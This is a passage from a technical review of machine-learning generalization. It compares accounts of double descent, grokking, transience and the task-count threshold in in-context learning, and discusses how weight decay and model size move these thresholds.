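Two changes reduce this error. One is to add a second example with an input of 1 and the same amount of noise, which brings the best-fitting weight down to about 1.10. The other is to keep the single example and add a second weight, whose input in that example is 1 but which has no real effect on the target. Many pairs of weights now fit the example exactly, and the smallest pair is roughly 0.001 and 0.11. This pair misses the true weight almost entirely, but its distance from the correct pair is about 1 instead of 10. More data and a larger model both help, and the error is largest with exactly one example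 for one weight.

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, gives the general version. The model has $d$ weights, the true weight vector has length 1, and the targets contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Gradient descent starts from zero and runs until it stops improving, with no weight decay. The error on new inputs, beyond the unavoidable noise, is approximately

$$\Big(1-\frac{n}{d}\Big) + \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n} \quad (n<d), \qquad\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d} \quad (n>d)$$

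The term $1-n/d$ is the part of the true vector that the examples have not yet revealed, and it shrinks steadily. The terms with $\sigma^2$ come from noise, and they grow without limit as $n$ approaches $d$ from either side. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the formula gives:

| Training examples, $n$ | Error beyond the unavoidable noise |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 |
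| 990 | 1.00 |
| 1,010 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 |

A model trained on 990 examples therefore does no better than one that always answers zero, while training on 900 examples removes four fifths of the error. Nakkiran's simulations with 1,000 weights closely match the formula.

The peak arises because, when $n$ is close to $d$, a new example lies mostly in directions that earlier examples already cover. To fit the target exactly, the model has to divide by the small part that points in a new direction, as it divided by 0.01 above, and this multiplies the noise. With far fewer examples than weights, a large part of each example points in a new direction, so the division is harmless.

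In this model, the same formula gives the solution on both sides of the peak, namely the smallest weights that fit the examples as closely as possible. Nothing in the model corresponds to a general solution replacing a stored one. The peak doesn't reflect a delay either, because Nakkiran's formula describes the end of training, when further steps would not lower the error.

A simplicity bias does play a part in double descent. When many sets of weights in a linear model fit the data, gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest norm, which is why extra weights help beyond the peak. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* applies the same reasoning to neural networks. It shows double descent in both a ResNet-18 and a linear model, and argues that larger models in the second descent can be more compressible despite similar training error. But in the linear case, the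 bias selects among solutions that all fit every training target exactly, including its noise, whereas in the circuit-efficiency explanation of grokking, it moves the network from a solution that memorizes the answers to one that does not.

### Patterns that develop at different speeds

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, propose that grokking and double descent over training time are the same process. In their model, a network contains several patterns, each a way of classifying some of the examples. The share of training examples that pattern $i$ classifies correctly grows along an S-shaped curve,

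$$p_i(t) = \frac{c_i}{1+e^{-s_i(t-b_i)}}$$

where $c_i$ is its final share, $s_i$ its speed and $b_i$ the time at which it grows fastest. Each pattern also has a fixed probability of being right on new data. A heuristic pattern is fast and generalizes well, an overfitting pattern is slightly slower and generalizes badly, and a third pattern is slow and generalizes well. The training procedure eventually prefers the slow one.

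An example with invented numbers shows how the three patterns produce a double descent. Suppose the heuristic covers half the examples and always generalizes, so test accuracy begins at 50%. The overfitting pattern then covers all the training examples but never generalizes. Where both patterns apply, the model averages them, and test accuracy falls to 25%. The slow pattern then covers 80% of the examples and takes precedence wherever it applies, which raises test accuracy to 85%. If the heuristic is absent and the slow pattern covers everything, test accuracy stays at zero for a long time and then rises to 100%, as in grokking.

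The recovery depends on the slow pattern taking precedence. If the model kept averaging, the grokking case would end at 50%. Davies and colleagues assume this precedence rather than derive it. Their model therefore shows that one set of equations can produce both curves, but not that networks work this way. With four adjustable numbers for each pattern, it could also produce many other curves.

"Unifying Grokking and Double Descent" also tests the claim that patterns develop with model size much as they do with training time. If so, grokking should appear as networks get larger. The experiment used small transformers trained on division modulo 97 for up to 400,000 steps, with vectors of different lengths representing the symbols. As the networks grew, test loss fell, rose steeply around the size that could fit the training set, and then fell again. Test accuracy improved only at sizes well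 beyond that point.

They also found that networks trained on modular division learn a real heuristic early, that zero divided by any number is zero. This produces a small bump in test accuracy before memorization pushes accuracy below chance. The same bump appears in the original grokking curves of Power and colleagues. On this evidence, grokking in modular division contains a faint double descent.

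They did not identify any of the three patterns in an image network. For double descent over training time, they rely on earlier work, including Heckel and Yilmaz's finding that the peak disappears when the faster-learning layers of a network take smaller steps. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that a fast decoder leads to memorizing in the toy model of grokking. Different learning speeds could therefore be a common cause of grokking and double descent over training time. The peak in linear regression at $n = d$ does not fit this account, because it remains after training has finished and no slower pattern is still developing.

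### Memorization capacity and the critical dataset size

*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory of circuit efficiency to account for model size. It compares the most examples a network of a given size can memorize with the critical dataset size $n_{crit}$. Memorization capacity rises with model size while $n_{crit}$ falls, so the two curves cross.

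Below the crossing, the outcome for a fixed number of examples $n$ depends on the size of the network. A very small network cannot store all the examples. It memorizes some, and because loss remains, it then develops a partial general solution. A medium-sized network can store them all, and since $n$ is below its $n_{crit}$, memorizing is also the more efficient solution, so it memorizes without generalizing. A large network groks because $n$ exceeds its $n_{crit}$. Test accuracy therefore rises, falls and rises again as the network grows. Above the crossing, the middle case never occurs, so larger networks should do better.

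They measured the two curves using transformers trained on addition modulo 113. Networks with a hidden size (the length of their internal vectors) of 64 needed 3,000 examples to generalize almost perfectly, and those with a size of 32 needed 4,000. To measure capacity, they gave all 12,769 sums random labels, with the same label for $a+b$ and $b+a$, and found that larger networks memorized more.

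The theory makes two predictions about double descent, and Huang and colleagues tested both:

- **Double descent should disappear when there are enough examples.** They trained networks with hidden sizes from 4 to 100. With 2,600 examples, test accuracy dropped to zero for hidden sizes between 24 and 40, then partly recovered. With 3,000 there was a shallower dip, and with 4,000 or 5,000 there was none.
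- **A harder rule should make it stronger.** A rule that is harder to represent should raise $n_{crit}$ and leave memorization capacity unchanged. They replaced $a+b$ with $(a+b)^2$ and again used 3,000 examples. The dip deepened, and test accuracy reached zero at a hidden size of 24.

These are real tests because the researchers derived the conditions for double descent from two separately measured curves. But they cover only small arithmetic problems, as the researchers acknowledge, and the mechanism differs from the one in linear regression. In the regression formula, removing the noise removes the peak. The sums contain no label errors, yet test accuracy still falls, because memorizing becomes both possible and efficient. One could treat a mismatch between the network and the rule as a kind of noise, as Nakkiran and colleagues do when the true function lies outside the model's family,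 but nobody has shown that this explains the dip in modular addition.

Huang and colleagues also mixed modular addition with subtraction with random labels, a task that has no rule. Networks then generalized on addition only when they were about 1,570 times larger than those trained on addition alone. They attribute this to smaller networks having no capacity left for a general solution once they have stored the random labels. Yet doubling the number of random labels from 3,000 to 6,000 hardly affected the size required, which is surprising if capacity is the limit.

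### Representation and readout

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, divide a network into two parts and follow each during training:

$$f(x) = W\,\phi(x)$$

The representation $\phi(x)$ is the list of numbers that the network computes from an input before its last layer, and the readout $W$ turns this list into a score for each label. The proposal is that the readout can adapt to the training examples faster than the representation improves, and that differences in these speeds produce both grokking and double descent over training time.

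They measure a representation by its critical dimension, the smallest number of dimensions onto which it can be randomly projected while a linear boundary still separates the labels. A lower critical dimension indicates a better representation. In modular addition, permutation composition and a problem that depends on the parity of three hidden input values, the critical dimension was already falling before test accuracy began to rise. This early period accounted for 20% to 80% of the total fall on training data and 5% to 50% on test data. This is evidence against a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which features begin to change only when the network groks. During the same period, updates to the readout favored the training examples over the test examples, a bias that was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking.

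In double descent, the representation and the readout behave differently. When a network was trained on data with wrong labels, its critical dimension rose as test accuracy fell, so the representation was getting worse. A new readout fitted to the same representation with correct labels outperformed the network's own. During the recovery, updates to the readout matched the wrong labels better than the correct ones. Without the wrong labels, the double descent and all these signs disappeared.

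The decomposition can describe both phenomena, but as different processes. In grokking, the representation improves all along and eventually catches up with the readout, whereas in double descent, label noise damages the representation. Chou and colleagues therefore classify their double descent example as spurious learning. The result shows that noise caused the peak in that example, but they did not test whether changing the relative speeds of the representation and readout would move it.

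Another 2026 paper, *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, gives a more favorable picture of the recovery. Kubo, Uda and Iida trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. The largest, with seven layers, learned only the correctly labeled images during the first 100 passes through the data. It then learned the wrong labels as well, and test loss rose until about pass 7,000. After that, test loss fell, although the network still reproduced the wrong labels. In its later layers, mislabeled images of a class produced increasingly different activity from correctly labeled ones, so the network appears to have kept these exceptions separate from the general rule. Two smaller networks fitted the training data equally well, but their test loss did not fall a second time.

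A network in this state has overfit without harming its performance on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) suggests that grokking may also be a transition into benign overfitting. It measures both phenomena with an effective number of parameters, calculated separately for training and test inputs. By this measure, larger networks do not necessarily compute more complex functions on new inputs, which could explain the second descent. The overlap is only partial, because a network trained on mislabeled images must keep storing the exceptions to fit its data, while a network that groks modular addition has none to store.

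### Training sequences and training tasks in one model

None of these comparisons includes the task-count threshold. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a model that is simple enough to solve and has both double descent and a transition in the number of tasks. The model is trained on the regression problem of Raventós and colleagues, with $M$ fixed task vectors of $d$ entries each, but it predicts only one target per sequence, after seeing $C$ examples. The number of training sequences, here $N$, is also fixed, and the model can train on the same sequences until its training error stops falling.

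The model is a simplified form of attention. It averages the products $y_i x_i$ over the examples in the sequence, which gives a rough estimate of the current task vector. It then combines this estimate with the new input through a matrix of $d(d+1)$ trained weights. The prediction is linear in these weights, so training is a linear regression with about $d^2$ unknowns and one equation per sequence.

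Double descent follows as it did in the small example. With unlimited tasks and long sequences, and with almost no weight penalty, the error on new tasks is

$$1-\tau+\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\tau} \quad (\tau<1), \qquad\qquad \frac{\sigma^2\,\tau}{\tau-1} \quad (\tau>1), \qquad\qquad \tau = \frac{N}{d^2}$$

This is Nakkiran's formula with the unavoidable noise included, and with $N$ in place of $n$ and $d^2$ in place of $d$. The error peaks when there are as many sequences as weights. A stronger weight penalty lowers the peak.

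The other transition concerns the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. When the number of sequences and their length are both very large, the gap is

$$\Big(1-\frac{M}{d}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}\,c\Big) \quad (M<d), \qquad\qquad 0 \quad (M>d)$$

where $c$ is the ratio of $N/d^2$ to $C/d$. If the noise is small and $c$ is not too large, the gap is close to $1-M/d$. There is a geometric reason for this value. Fewer than $d$ task vectors leave some directions unexplored, and on average a new task vector has a share $1-M/d$ of its squared length in those directions. With 100 dimensions and 50 tasks, half of it lies outside what the training data could reveal. When sequences are shorter, the gap does not vanish at $M = d$ but shrinks in proportion to $d/M$.

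| | Peak in test error | Transition in the number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| What has to increase | Training sequences, $N$ | Distinct tasks, $M$ |
| Where it occurs | $N \approx d^2$ | $M \approx d$ |
| Location for $d = 100$ | 10,000 sequences | 100 tasks |
| Location for $d = 200$ | 40,000 sequences | 200 tasks |
| What changes | Errors on training tasks and on new tasks both rise, then fall | The gap between the two errors closes |

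Lu and colleagues checked the theory against simulations because some steps of the derivation are plausible but not rigorous. They also trained transformers with $d$ equal to 20, 40 and 80 on fixed sets of sequences. The number of sequences at the peak grew as $d$ to a power between 1.66 and 2.13, depending on the architecture, while the theory predicts a power of 2. In a transformer with two attention blocks, the gap between new and training tasks approached zero when $M$ was somewhat below $d$.

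The two transitions are therefore independent. With 1,000 tasks in 100 dimensions, the model has more than enough tasks, but its error on new tasks still peaks at about 10,000 sequences. With a million sequences but only 50 tasks, it is far past the peak but still does much worse on new tasks than on old ones. A single crossing point would have to be at both $d^2$ sequences and $d$ tasks. A single mechanism would have to produce two separate crossings, and it would then do little to explain why either occurs where it does.

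A defender of the common explanation can object that the model leaves out the competition between memorizing and generalizing solutions. Its weights can record which directions the training tasks cover, but they cannot implement a weighted average over a stored list of tasks. That average is the memorizing solution in the experiment of Raventós and colleagues, and the number of tasks it needs to do well on new ones grows exponentially with $d$. The objection is sound, so the theory separates double descent from the task-count threshold but gives little evidence about whether grokking and the threshold share a cause.

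The theory's scaling nevertheless agrees with that experiment, where the threshold doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled. But the experiment's threshold was about 2,000 tasks per dimension instead of the theory's one. The agreement is suggestive at most, because the two studies define the transition differently and three thresholds rounded to powers of two can't establish a law.

The experiment of Raventós and colleagues also separates the task-count threshold from double descent. Their networks saw each sequence only once, so they had no fixed set of sequences to fit exactly and hence no interpolation threshold in $N$, but the task-count threshold still appeared. Lu and colleagues likewise expect their double descent not to carry over to training on a constant supply of fresh sequences, which is close to how developers train large language models.

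## Whether longer training helps or undoes generalization

In grokking, a network that keeps training on the same examples moves from a memorizing solution to a general one. Networks that train on a fixed set of tasks often move the other way, learning to solve new tasks and then losing that ability even though their training loss continues to fall. This loss of ability is called transience.

How longer training affects generalization can help distinguish the explanations. If a network keeps whichever solution it learns first, longer training should make little difference. If weight decay moves it toward the solution with smaller weights, a network trained on enough tasks should keep the general one. If it continues to lower its training loss, it should eventually replace the general solution with a memorizing one that fits the training tasks better.

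### The discovery of transience

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each training sequence contained eight labeled images, followed by a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy the label from them. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorize each character's label. Either strategy could solve every training sequence.

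The researchers tested the two strategies separately. To test copying, they showed four images each of two characters and assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random, so memorized labels were useless and guessing would give 50% accuracy. To test memorization, they used sequences in which none of the eight images matched the ninth.

A 12-layer network trained on 1,600 characters, with 20 images of each, first became good at copying. Its accuracy on the copying test then peaked and declined until the ability disappeared, while memorization slowly improved and training loss kept falling. Most runs lasted 50 million steps. An earlier study by Chan and colleagues used the same settings but stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so copying had looked permanent.

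Copying had also faded in that earlier study when some training sequences contained no matching image, which is expected because copying cannot answer those sequences. In the later experiment, copying faded even though every sequence contained a match.

Singh and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that copying fades because the network slowly moves toward the very slightly lower loss that memorizing gives. Attention never gives all its weight to the matching images, so a copied label is always mixed with a little of the others, which limits the network's confidence in a way that memorization does not. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the network grows more confident in the correct label, so training would keep slightly favoring memorization.

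The number of tasks affects how quickly this happens. To separate the number of tasks from the number of examples, the researchers compared two datasets of 256,000 images, one with 12,800 characters and 20 images of each, the other with 1,600 characters and 160 images of each. Copying peaked higher and declined more slowly with more characters, perhaps because each character appeared less often.

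Uneven data also slowed the decline. When a character's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, so that a few characters were common and most were rare, copying peaked much later and then faded slowly. When frequency fell with the square of the rank, copying never emerged. Singh and colleagues suggest that natural language's similar skew and many distinct items may explain why nobody had yet reported transience in large language models.

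Wurgaft and colleagues saw the same pattern at intermediate numbers of tasks, where networks shifted toward memorizing, although in classification only one or two task counts showed it often. With many tasks, the networks often kept generalizing until training ended at 100,000 steps. Researchers disagree about whether the networks would have kept generalizing indefinitely.

### More training on either side of the threshold

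Raventós and colleagues located the task-count threshold by finding the number of tasks at which the effect of longer training changes. Below the threshold, a network that trains for longer on a fixed list of tasks relies more on the list, while above it more training brings the network closer to ridge regression, even though the network sees each task more often.

The researchers increased the number of sequences per step from 256 to 512 and 1,024, keeping the number of steps at 500,000. With $2^{15}$ tasks, this raises the number of sequences per task from about 3,900 to about 15,600. The effect of the extra sequences reversed on both training and new tasks. Doubling the number of steps had almost the same effect as doubling the sequences per step, and the threshold did not move. They infer that, with unlimited sequences per task, the gradual change from memorizing to ridge regression would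 become abrupt.

One objection is that the networks above the threshold had not trained for long enough to begin memorizing. To check this, Raventós and colleagues followed a smaller, 4-layer network, whose threshold lies between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, for 2 million steps. With up to $2^{10}$ tasks, the distance between its predictions and those of ridge regression fell to a minimum and then rose again. The step at which the minimum occurred, here $t_{ridge}$, followed

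$$t_{ridge} \propto M^{0.47}$$

so four times as many tasks roughly doubled it. Above $2^{10}$ tasks the pattern broke, and the distance was still falling when training ended. Had the scaling continued, a network with $2^{12}$ tasks would have turned back only about twice as late as one with $2^{10}$. Above the threshold, the learning curves also looked very similar to that of a network trained on unlimited tasks, which has no list to memorize.

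This is good but not conclusive evidence against the objection, because a smooth continuation of the trend would have produced a visible turn. The learning rate rose during the first half of each run and fell during the second, so the last part of training changed the networks little. Raventós and colleagues note that their runs are finite and use a decaying learning rate.

### A delay that grows faster than the number of tasks

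Wurgaft and colleagues reach a different conclusion from their formula for the log-odds of memorizing, in which evidence from the training data gradually overcomes a preference for simplicity. The network is halfway between the two predictors when the log-odds are zero, that is, when

$$\gamma\, t^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M) = \Delta K(M)^{\beta}$$

Solving for $t$ gives the time at which memorizing takes over:

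$$t_{mem}(M) = \left[\frac{\Delta K(M)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

More tasks raise the complexity term in the numerator and lower the loss difference in the denominator, and the outer exponent, which is above 1, magnifies both effects. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss difference is proportional to $1/M$, the complexity term is proportional to $M^{0.5}$, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The fraction then grows as $M^{1.5}$ and the delay as $M^3$, so doubling the number of tasks makes the delay eight times as long.

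In their urn experiments, the measured delay grew faster than linearly and mostly matched the formula. The last two points departed from it because the networks moved toward memorizing more slowly than predicted. The researchers chose a learning rate that decreased during training because it made networks follow the formula more closely, but a longer run or a small change in the length of the warm-up could remove most of this benefit.

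The delay is finite for any finite $M$, because the loss difference never reaches zero. Wurgaft and colleagues add that if the two predictors' answers become nearly identical, the delay could approach infinity, and the general solution would then last no matter how long training continued.

They also present direct evidence against the claim that networks above the threshold only get closer to the general solution. Their measure is the relative distance

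$$d_{rel} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d_{gen} - d_{mem}}{d_{0}}\right)$$

where $d_{gen}$ and $d_{mem}$ are the distances from the network's predictions to those of the general and memorizing predictors, and $d_0$ is the distance between the two predictors. It is 0 for a network that matches the general predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorizing predictor. In regression with 256 or 512 tasks, the networks still generalized after 100,000 steps, but the relative distance had been rising throughout.

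A network's relative distance can shift toward memorizing even as the network moves closer to both predictors. Suppose the predictors are 1 apart and a network is 0.5 from the general one and 1.0 from the memorizing one. Its relative distance is then 0.25. If these distances later fall to 0.3 and 0.7, its relative distance rises to 0.3. Wurgaft and colleagues report this shift in networks that moved closer to both predictors, and explain that the networks approached the memorizing one faster.

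They call this a refutation, which is too strong. Raventós and colleagues measured the distance to ridge regression itself, and that distance was falling in the new experiment too. The relative distance does suggest that the networks were absorbing information about the particular training tasks. The claim that they would eventually move away from ridge regression is extrapolated from networks trained on fewer tasks, such as 64, where the distance to the general predictor fell to a minimum and then grew. Wurgaft and colleagues think such a turn is likely at every number of tasks they examined, although it might require very long training.

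The two groups also use "threshold" differently. Wurgaft and colleagues count 256 and 512 tasks as above it because generalization lasted for the whole run. For Raventós and colleagues, the threshold is the point at which the effect of more training reverses. A network that would eventually turn away from ridge regression is below the threshold in this sense, even if it generalizes throughout a run of ordinary length. The dispute is therefore partly about which networks the claim covers and partly about whether any number of tasks is large enough to prevent that turn.

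### Two thresholds in Markov chains

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) argue that such a number exists, and that there is also a lower threshold. Each of their tasks is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. Each chain has 10 states, so 100 transition probabilities define it. They drew $M$ chains at random, kept them fixed, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences generated by the chains.

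A network can solve this problem for any chain by finding earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence and counting which states followed them. Alternatively, it can recognize which of the $M$ chains produced the sequence, then recall that chain's probabilities from its weights. Recognition predicts well from shorter sequences but fails on new chains.

Early in training, networks predicted from how often each state had appeared, ignoring the order of states. With fewer than about 94 chains (the lower threshold $M_1^*$), they went on to memorize. With more, they abruptly learned the accurate general solution, and the time this took did not depend on the number of chains, $M$.

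Gibson and colleagues attribute $M_1^*$ to a race between memorizing and the general solution. They tested this by changing the speeds directly:

- They slowed the learning of the general circuit by altering the updates to one of its parts, without changing the network's architecture. The threshold roughly doubled.
- They sped up memorizing by telling a late layer of the network which chain had produced each sequence. The threshold rose about tenfold.

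These interventions give stronger evidence for a race than a theory that matched a learning curve would. The outcome near the threshold also fits a race. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains, some learned the general solution early and the others had not learned it after 50,000 steps, much as in Nguyen and Reddy's copying experiment.

Winning the race does not make the general solution permanent. Between the two thresholds, networks generalized for a time and then began to memorize, which gave them a lower training loss. This counts against a pure race explanation, in which the solution learned first would stay. The researchers measured the delay from the appearance of the general solution until the training loss fell below the loss of the best general predictor, which requires some memorization. The delay grew as

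$$\Delta t \propto (M_2^* - M)^{-\gamma_2}, \qquad \gamma_2 \approx 2, \qquad M_2^* \approx 7{,}000$$

where $M_2^*$ is the upper threshold, and $\gamma_2$ is unrelated to the $\gamma$ in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula. Leaving aside an offset that the researchers included in the fit, the delay with 4,000 chains would be 4 times as long as with 1,000, and with 6,000 chains 36 times as long. At 7,000 it would be infinite.

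The share of training chains that networks memorize gives a second estimate of $M_2^*$. This share declines beyond about 256 chains, and a straight line through the results reaches zero at around 5,000. The two estimates agree reasonably well, but both are extrapolations. The first depends on median delays from four runs at each $M$, and a curve that becomes infinite at 7,000 can look much like a steep power of $M$ at smaller values. No experiment showed a network that would never memorize, and Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that a network with more than $M_2^*$ chains might still memorize with enough training.

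Their proposed mechanism makes the upper threshold more plausible. By tracing which parts of the network pass information to each other, they found that memorizing networks condense the sequence into a single vector that identifies the chain. A later layer, the decoder, turns this vector into that chain's probabilities. When they replaced the vector with one from a different chain's sequence, the network predicted according to the other chain. They suggest that with too many chains, the network can no longer reliably store and retrieve each chain's probabilities.

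To test this, they built a reduced model containing only the memorizing circuit and searched for the number of chains at which it stopped outperforming the general predictor on training data. That number grew roughly exponentially with the length of the identifying vector, up to a length of about 100. Removing one layer from the decoder cut it to a tenth, while adding a layer to the part that reads the sequence barely changed it. The bottleneck therefore seems to be mainly recalling the probabilities rather than recognizing the chain. Because the reduced model cannot form the usual general circuit, the experiment measures how much the memorizing circuit can store, but not which solution a full network would learn.

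### Comparing the three answers

Each group timed a different event, so their growth rates do not contradict each other directly.

| | Raventós and colleagues | Wurgaft and colleagues | Gibson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Regression vectors | Urns, for the delay measurements | Markov chains |
| Event timed | Predictions closest to ridge regression | Predictions halfway between the two predictors | From learning the general solution to a training loss below that of the general predictor |
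| Growth with $M$ | $M^{0.47}$ up to $2^{10}$ tasks, then no turn within the run | Faster than linear | $(7{,}000 - M)^{-2}$ |
| Outcome at large $M$ | Networks keep approaching the general solution | Memorizing takes over after a very long delay, which could become infinite | The general solution lasts |

The exponent of 0.47 and the faster-than-linear delay, for example, can both be right. A network comes closest to ridge regression while it is still learning the solutions, a period that Wurgaft and colleagues exclude from their formula. It may then take much longer to get halfway to the memorizing predictor.

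Earlier studies of the task-count threshold also seem to have measured different thresholds. Nguyen and Reddy asked whether a network learns to copy before it memorizes, which corresponds to $M_1^*$. Raventós and colleagues asked when further training stops moving a network away from the general solution, which corresponds to $M_2^*$. Their smaller network had a lower threshold than their larger one, as one would expect if the threshold depends on how much a network can store. A study that trains every network for the same number of steps and only checks at the end whether it solves new tasks would find a value between $M_1^*$ and $M_2^*$.

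The disagreement is over the largest values of $M$. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula penalizes the memorizing solution more heavily as tasks are added but assumes that the network can always implement it. A network with a fixed number of weights, stored to limited precision, cannot memorize an unlimited number of tasks, so Gibson and colleagues are probably right that full memorization is possible only up to some limit. Beyond that limit, a network could still store a few tasks, or some coarse facts about the whole set, and drift slightly toward them. This would be consistent with the rising relative distance without implying that the general solution eventually disappears.

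The criterion that Gibson and colleagues used for Markov chains could settle the question for regression too. If a network's training loss falls below that of ridge regression, the network must be using information about its training tasks. Applying this test to networks trained on well over $2^{15}$ tasks for much longer than 2 million steps would distinguish a permanent general solution from one that is lost after a very long delay better than the distance measures do.

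### Whether ungrokking is the same process

Ungrokking looks like the single-task counterpart of transience. In both, a network learns a general solution and then loses it because the training set contains too few examples or tasks, though the network still performs well on the training data.

Weight decay plays a different role, however. Singh and colleagues found that a moderate penalty on squared weights kept copying from fading within the runs they tested, and that memorization rose and then faded instead. They conclude that copying needs smaller weights than memorizing does. The penalty also worked when they applied it only to the layers that process the images or only to the feed-forward layers, where other research locates stored facts, but not when they applied it only to the attention layers, which do the copying. In ungrokking, by contrast, weight decay drives the network away from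 the general solution, because the memorizing solution needs smaller weights when there are few examples.

The same inequality covers both ungrokking and transience. Memorizing has the lower total loss when its advantage in training loss, $\Delta$, exceeds $\frac{\lambda}{2}(S_{mem} - S_{gen})$, the weight penalty that the general solution would save. In ungrokking, $\Delta$ is close to zero, and memorizing has the lower total because $S_{mem}$ is smaller than $S_{gen}$. In transience, $S_{mem}$ is larger, and memorizing has the lower total only if $\lambda$ is small enough for $\Delta$ to exceed the extra penalty. Stronger weight decay should therefore prevent transience but not ungrokking. Singh and colleagues' results support the prediction about transience only up to a point, since copying faded again under the strongest penalties, apparently because the network could then learn neither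 solution well.

The experiments also differ in whether the training data changes. Varma and colleagues removed training examples after a network had already grokked, whereas transience appears in networks that train on the same set of tasks throughout. A network trained on too few sums from the start usually memorizes them immediately and has no general solution to lose.

Transience is closer to ordinary overfitting. Gibson and colleagues interpret the temporary general solution in their networks as a form of overfitting. The image networks that Kubo and colleagues trained with wrong labels behaved similarly, and there too only memorizing could lower the training loss. The largest of those networks later recovered on new images, but no transience experiment has shown a comparable recovery on new tasks.

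The counterpart of ungrokking would train a network on unlimited regression tasks until it matches ridge regression, then continue on a small fixed subset of tasks with several strengths of weight decay. If the network stops matching ridge regression only when weight decay is weak, the cause is the loss gap, as in transience. If this happens at every strength, storing the subset must also take a smaller weight norm than the general solution, as in ungrokking.

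## How weight decay and model size move the thresholds

Stronger weight decay lowers the task-count threshold $M^*$ but leaves the critical dataset size $n_{crit}$ unchanged. If the two thresholds were the same kind of crossing point, changing either weight decay or network size while keeping the training data fixed should move both in the same direction.

### Weight decay and the critical dataset size

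Varma and colleagues predicted that the weight decay strength $\lambda$ would affect how long grokking takes but not the value of $n_{crit}$, because in their theory $n_{crit}$ depends only on the relative efficiency of the two circuits.

They tested this with ungrokking. They took networks that had already grokked and kept training them on smaller subsets of the sums until test accuracy settled. They then plotted final test accuracy against subset size, with one curve for each weight decay strength $\lambda$. The curves were almost identical, and accuracy collapsed at the same subset size on all of them. They repeated the experiment on nine other problems, with 100,000 steps of training on the subset, and for most of these the transition again did not depend on $\lambda$.

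This is a good test because it starts from a network that has already grokked. A network that starts from random weights must first find the general solution, and weak weight decay can make the search longer than the run. According to *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, the delay should be roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$. Its networks took 12,700 steps at $\lambda = 0.1$, so they should need more than 100,000 at $\lambda = 0.01$, where all ten runs failed. In those ten runs, the paper's measure of weight size had fallen by only about a fifth after memorization, compared with about 86% in the runs that grokked at 0.1. The failed networks may have needed more time, but counting only successful runs would lead to the conclusion that weaker weight decay raises the number of examples required.

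The delay follows a similar pattern in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, where raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut the delay in a feed-forward network from about 220,000 steps to 25,000. The best $\lambda$ for a transformer in the same study was 5, which is 5,000 times 0.001. The two networks used different optimizers (the procedures that turn the loss into weight updates), which apply weight decay differently, so values of $\lambda$ from different papers are not directly comparable.

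Networks trained with stronger weight decay also grok at a smaller weight norm. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), the norm at grokking was about 63 with $\lambda = 0.3$, 55 with $\lambda = 1$ and 49 with $\lambda = 3$. At $\lambda = 3$, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the time to grok sevenfold, but the norm at grokking stayed between 48.7 and 49.1. These results are compatible with Varma and colleagues' account, in which stronger weight decay shrinks the whole network without changing which circuit is more efficient.

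The independence from $\lambda$ cannot hold at every strength, because extreme weight decay stops a network from learning at all. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks with about 12,000 weights on 80% of the addition table modulo 10. Without weight decay, 20% of runs grokked, compared with 27% at $\lambda = 0.01$, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1, where the best accuracy on held-out sums averaged 2%. Varma and colleagues' prediction is about which solution a network keeps, and it applies only when weight decay is weak enough for the network to fit its training data.

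### Weight decay and the task-count threshold

Raventós and colleagues added weight decay to their 8-layer regression network and raised its strength over three orders of magnitude. At each strength, they located the threshold $M^*$ by their usual method, this time comparing 256 with 512 sequences per step. The threshold fell consistently as weight decay increased.

With stronger weight decay, the networks needed fewer tasks to adopt the general solution but carried it out less accurately. Above the threshold $M^*$, the distance between their predictions and those of ridge regression leveled off at a higher value than with weaker weight decay.

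The loss gap between the two solutions explains the direction of the change, since the general solution wins only if the weight penalty it saves exceeds the training loss it gives up. Suppose that the gap shrinks as $M^{-a}$ and that the extra squared norm of the memorizing solution grows as $M^{b}$. Setting the saved penalty equal to the gap gives

$$\lambda\, M^{b} \propto M^{-a}, \qquad M^* \propto \lambda^{-1/(a+b)}$$

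A thousandfold increase in $\lambda$ would divide the threshold by about 32 if $a + b$ were 2, and by 10 if it were 3. Researchers could calculate $a$ from the exact formulas for the two predictors, estimate $b$ from the weight norms of trained networks, and compare the result with the measured slope. Raventós and colleagues report only that the threshold falls, so the loss-gap explanation predicts the right direction but has not passed a quantitative test.

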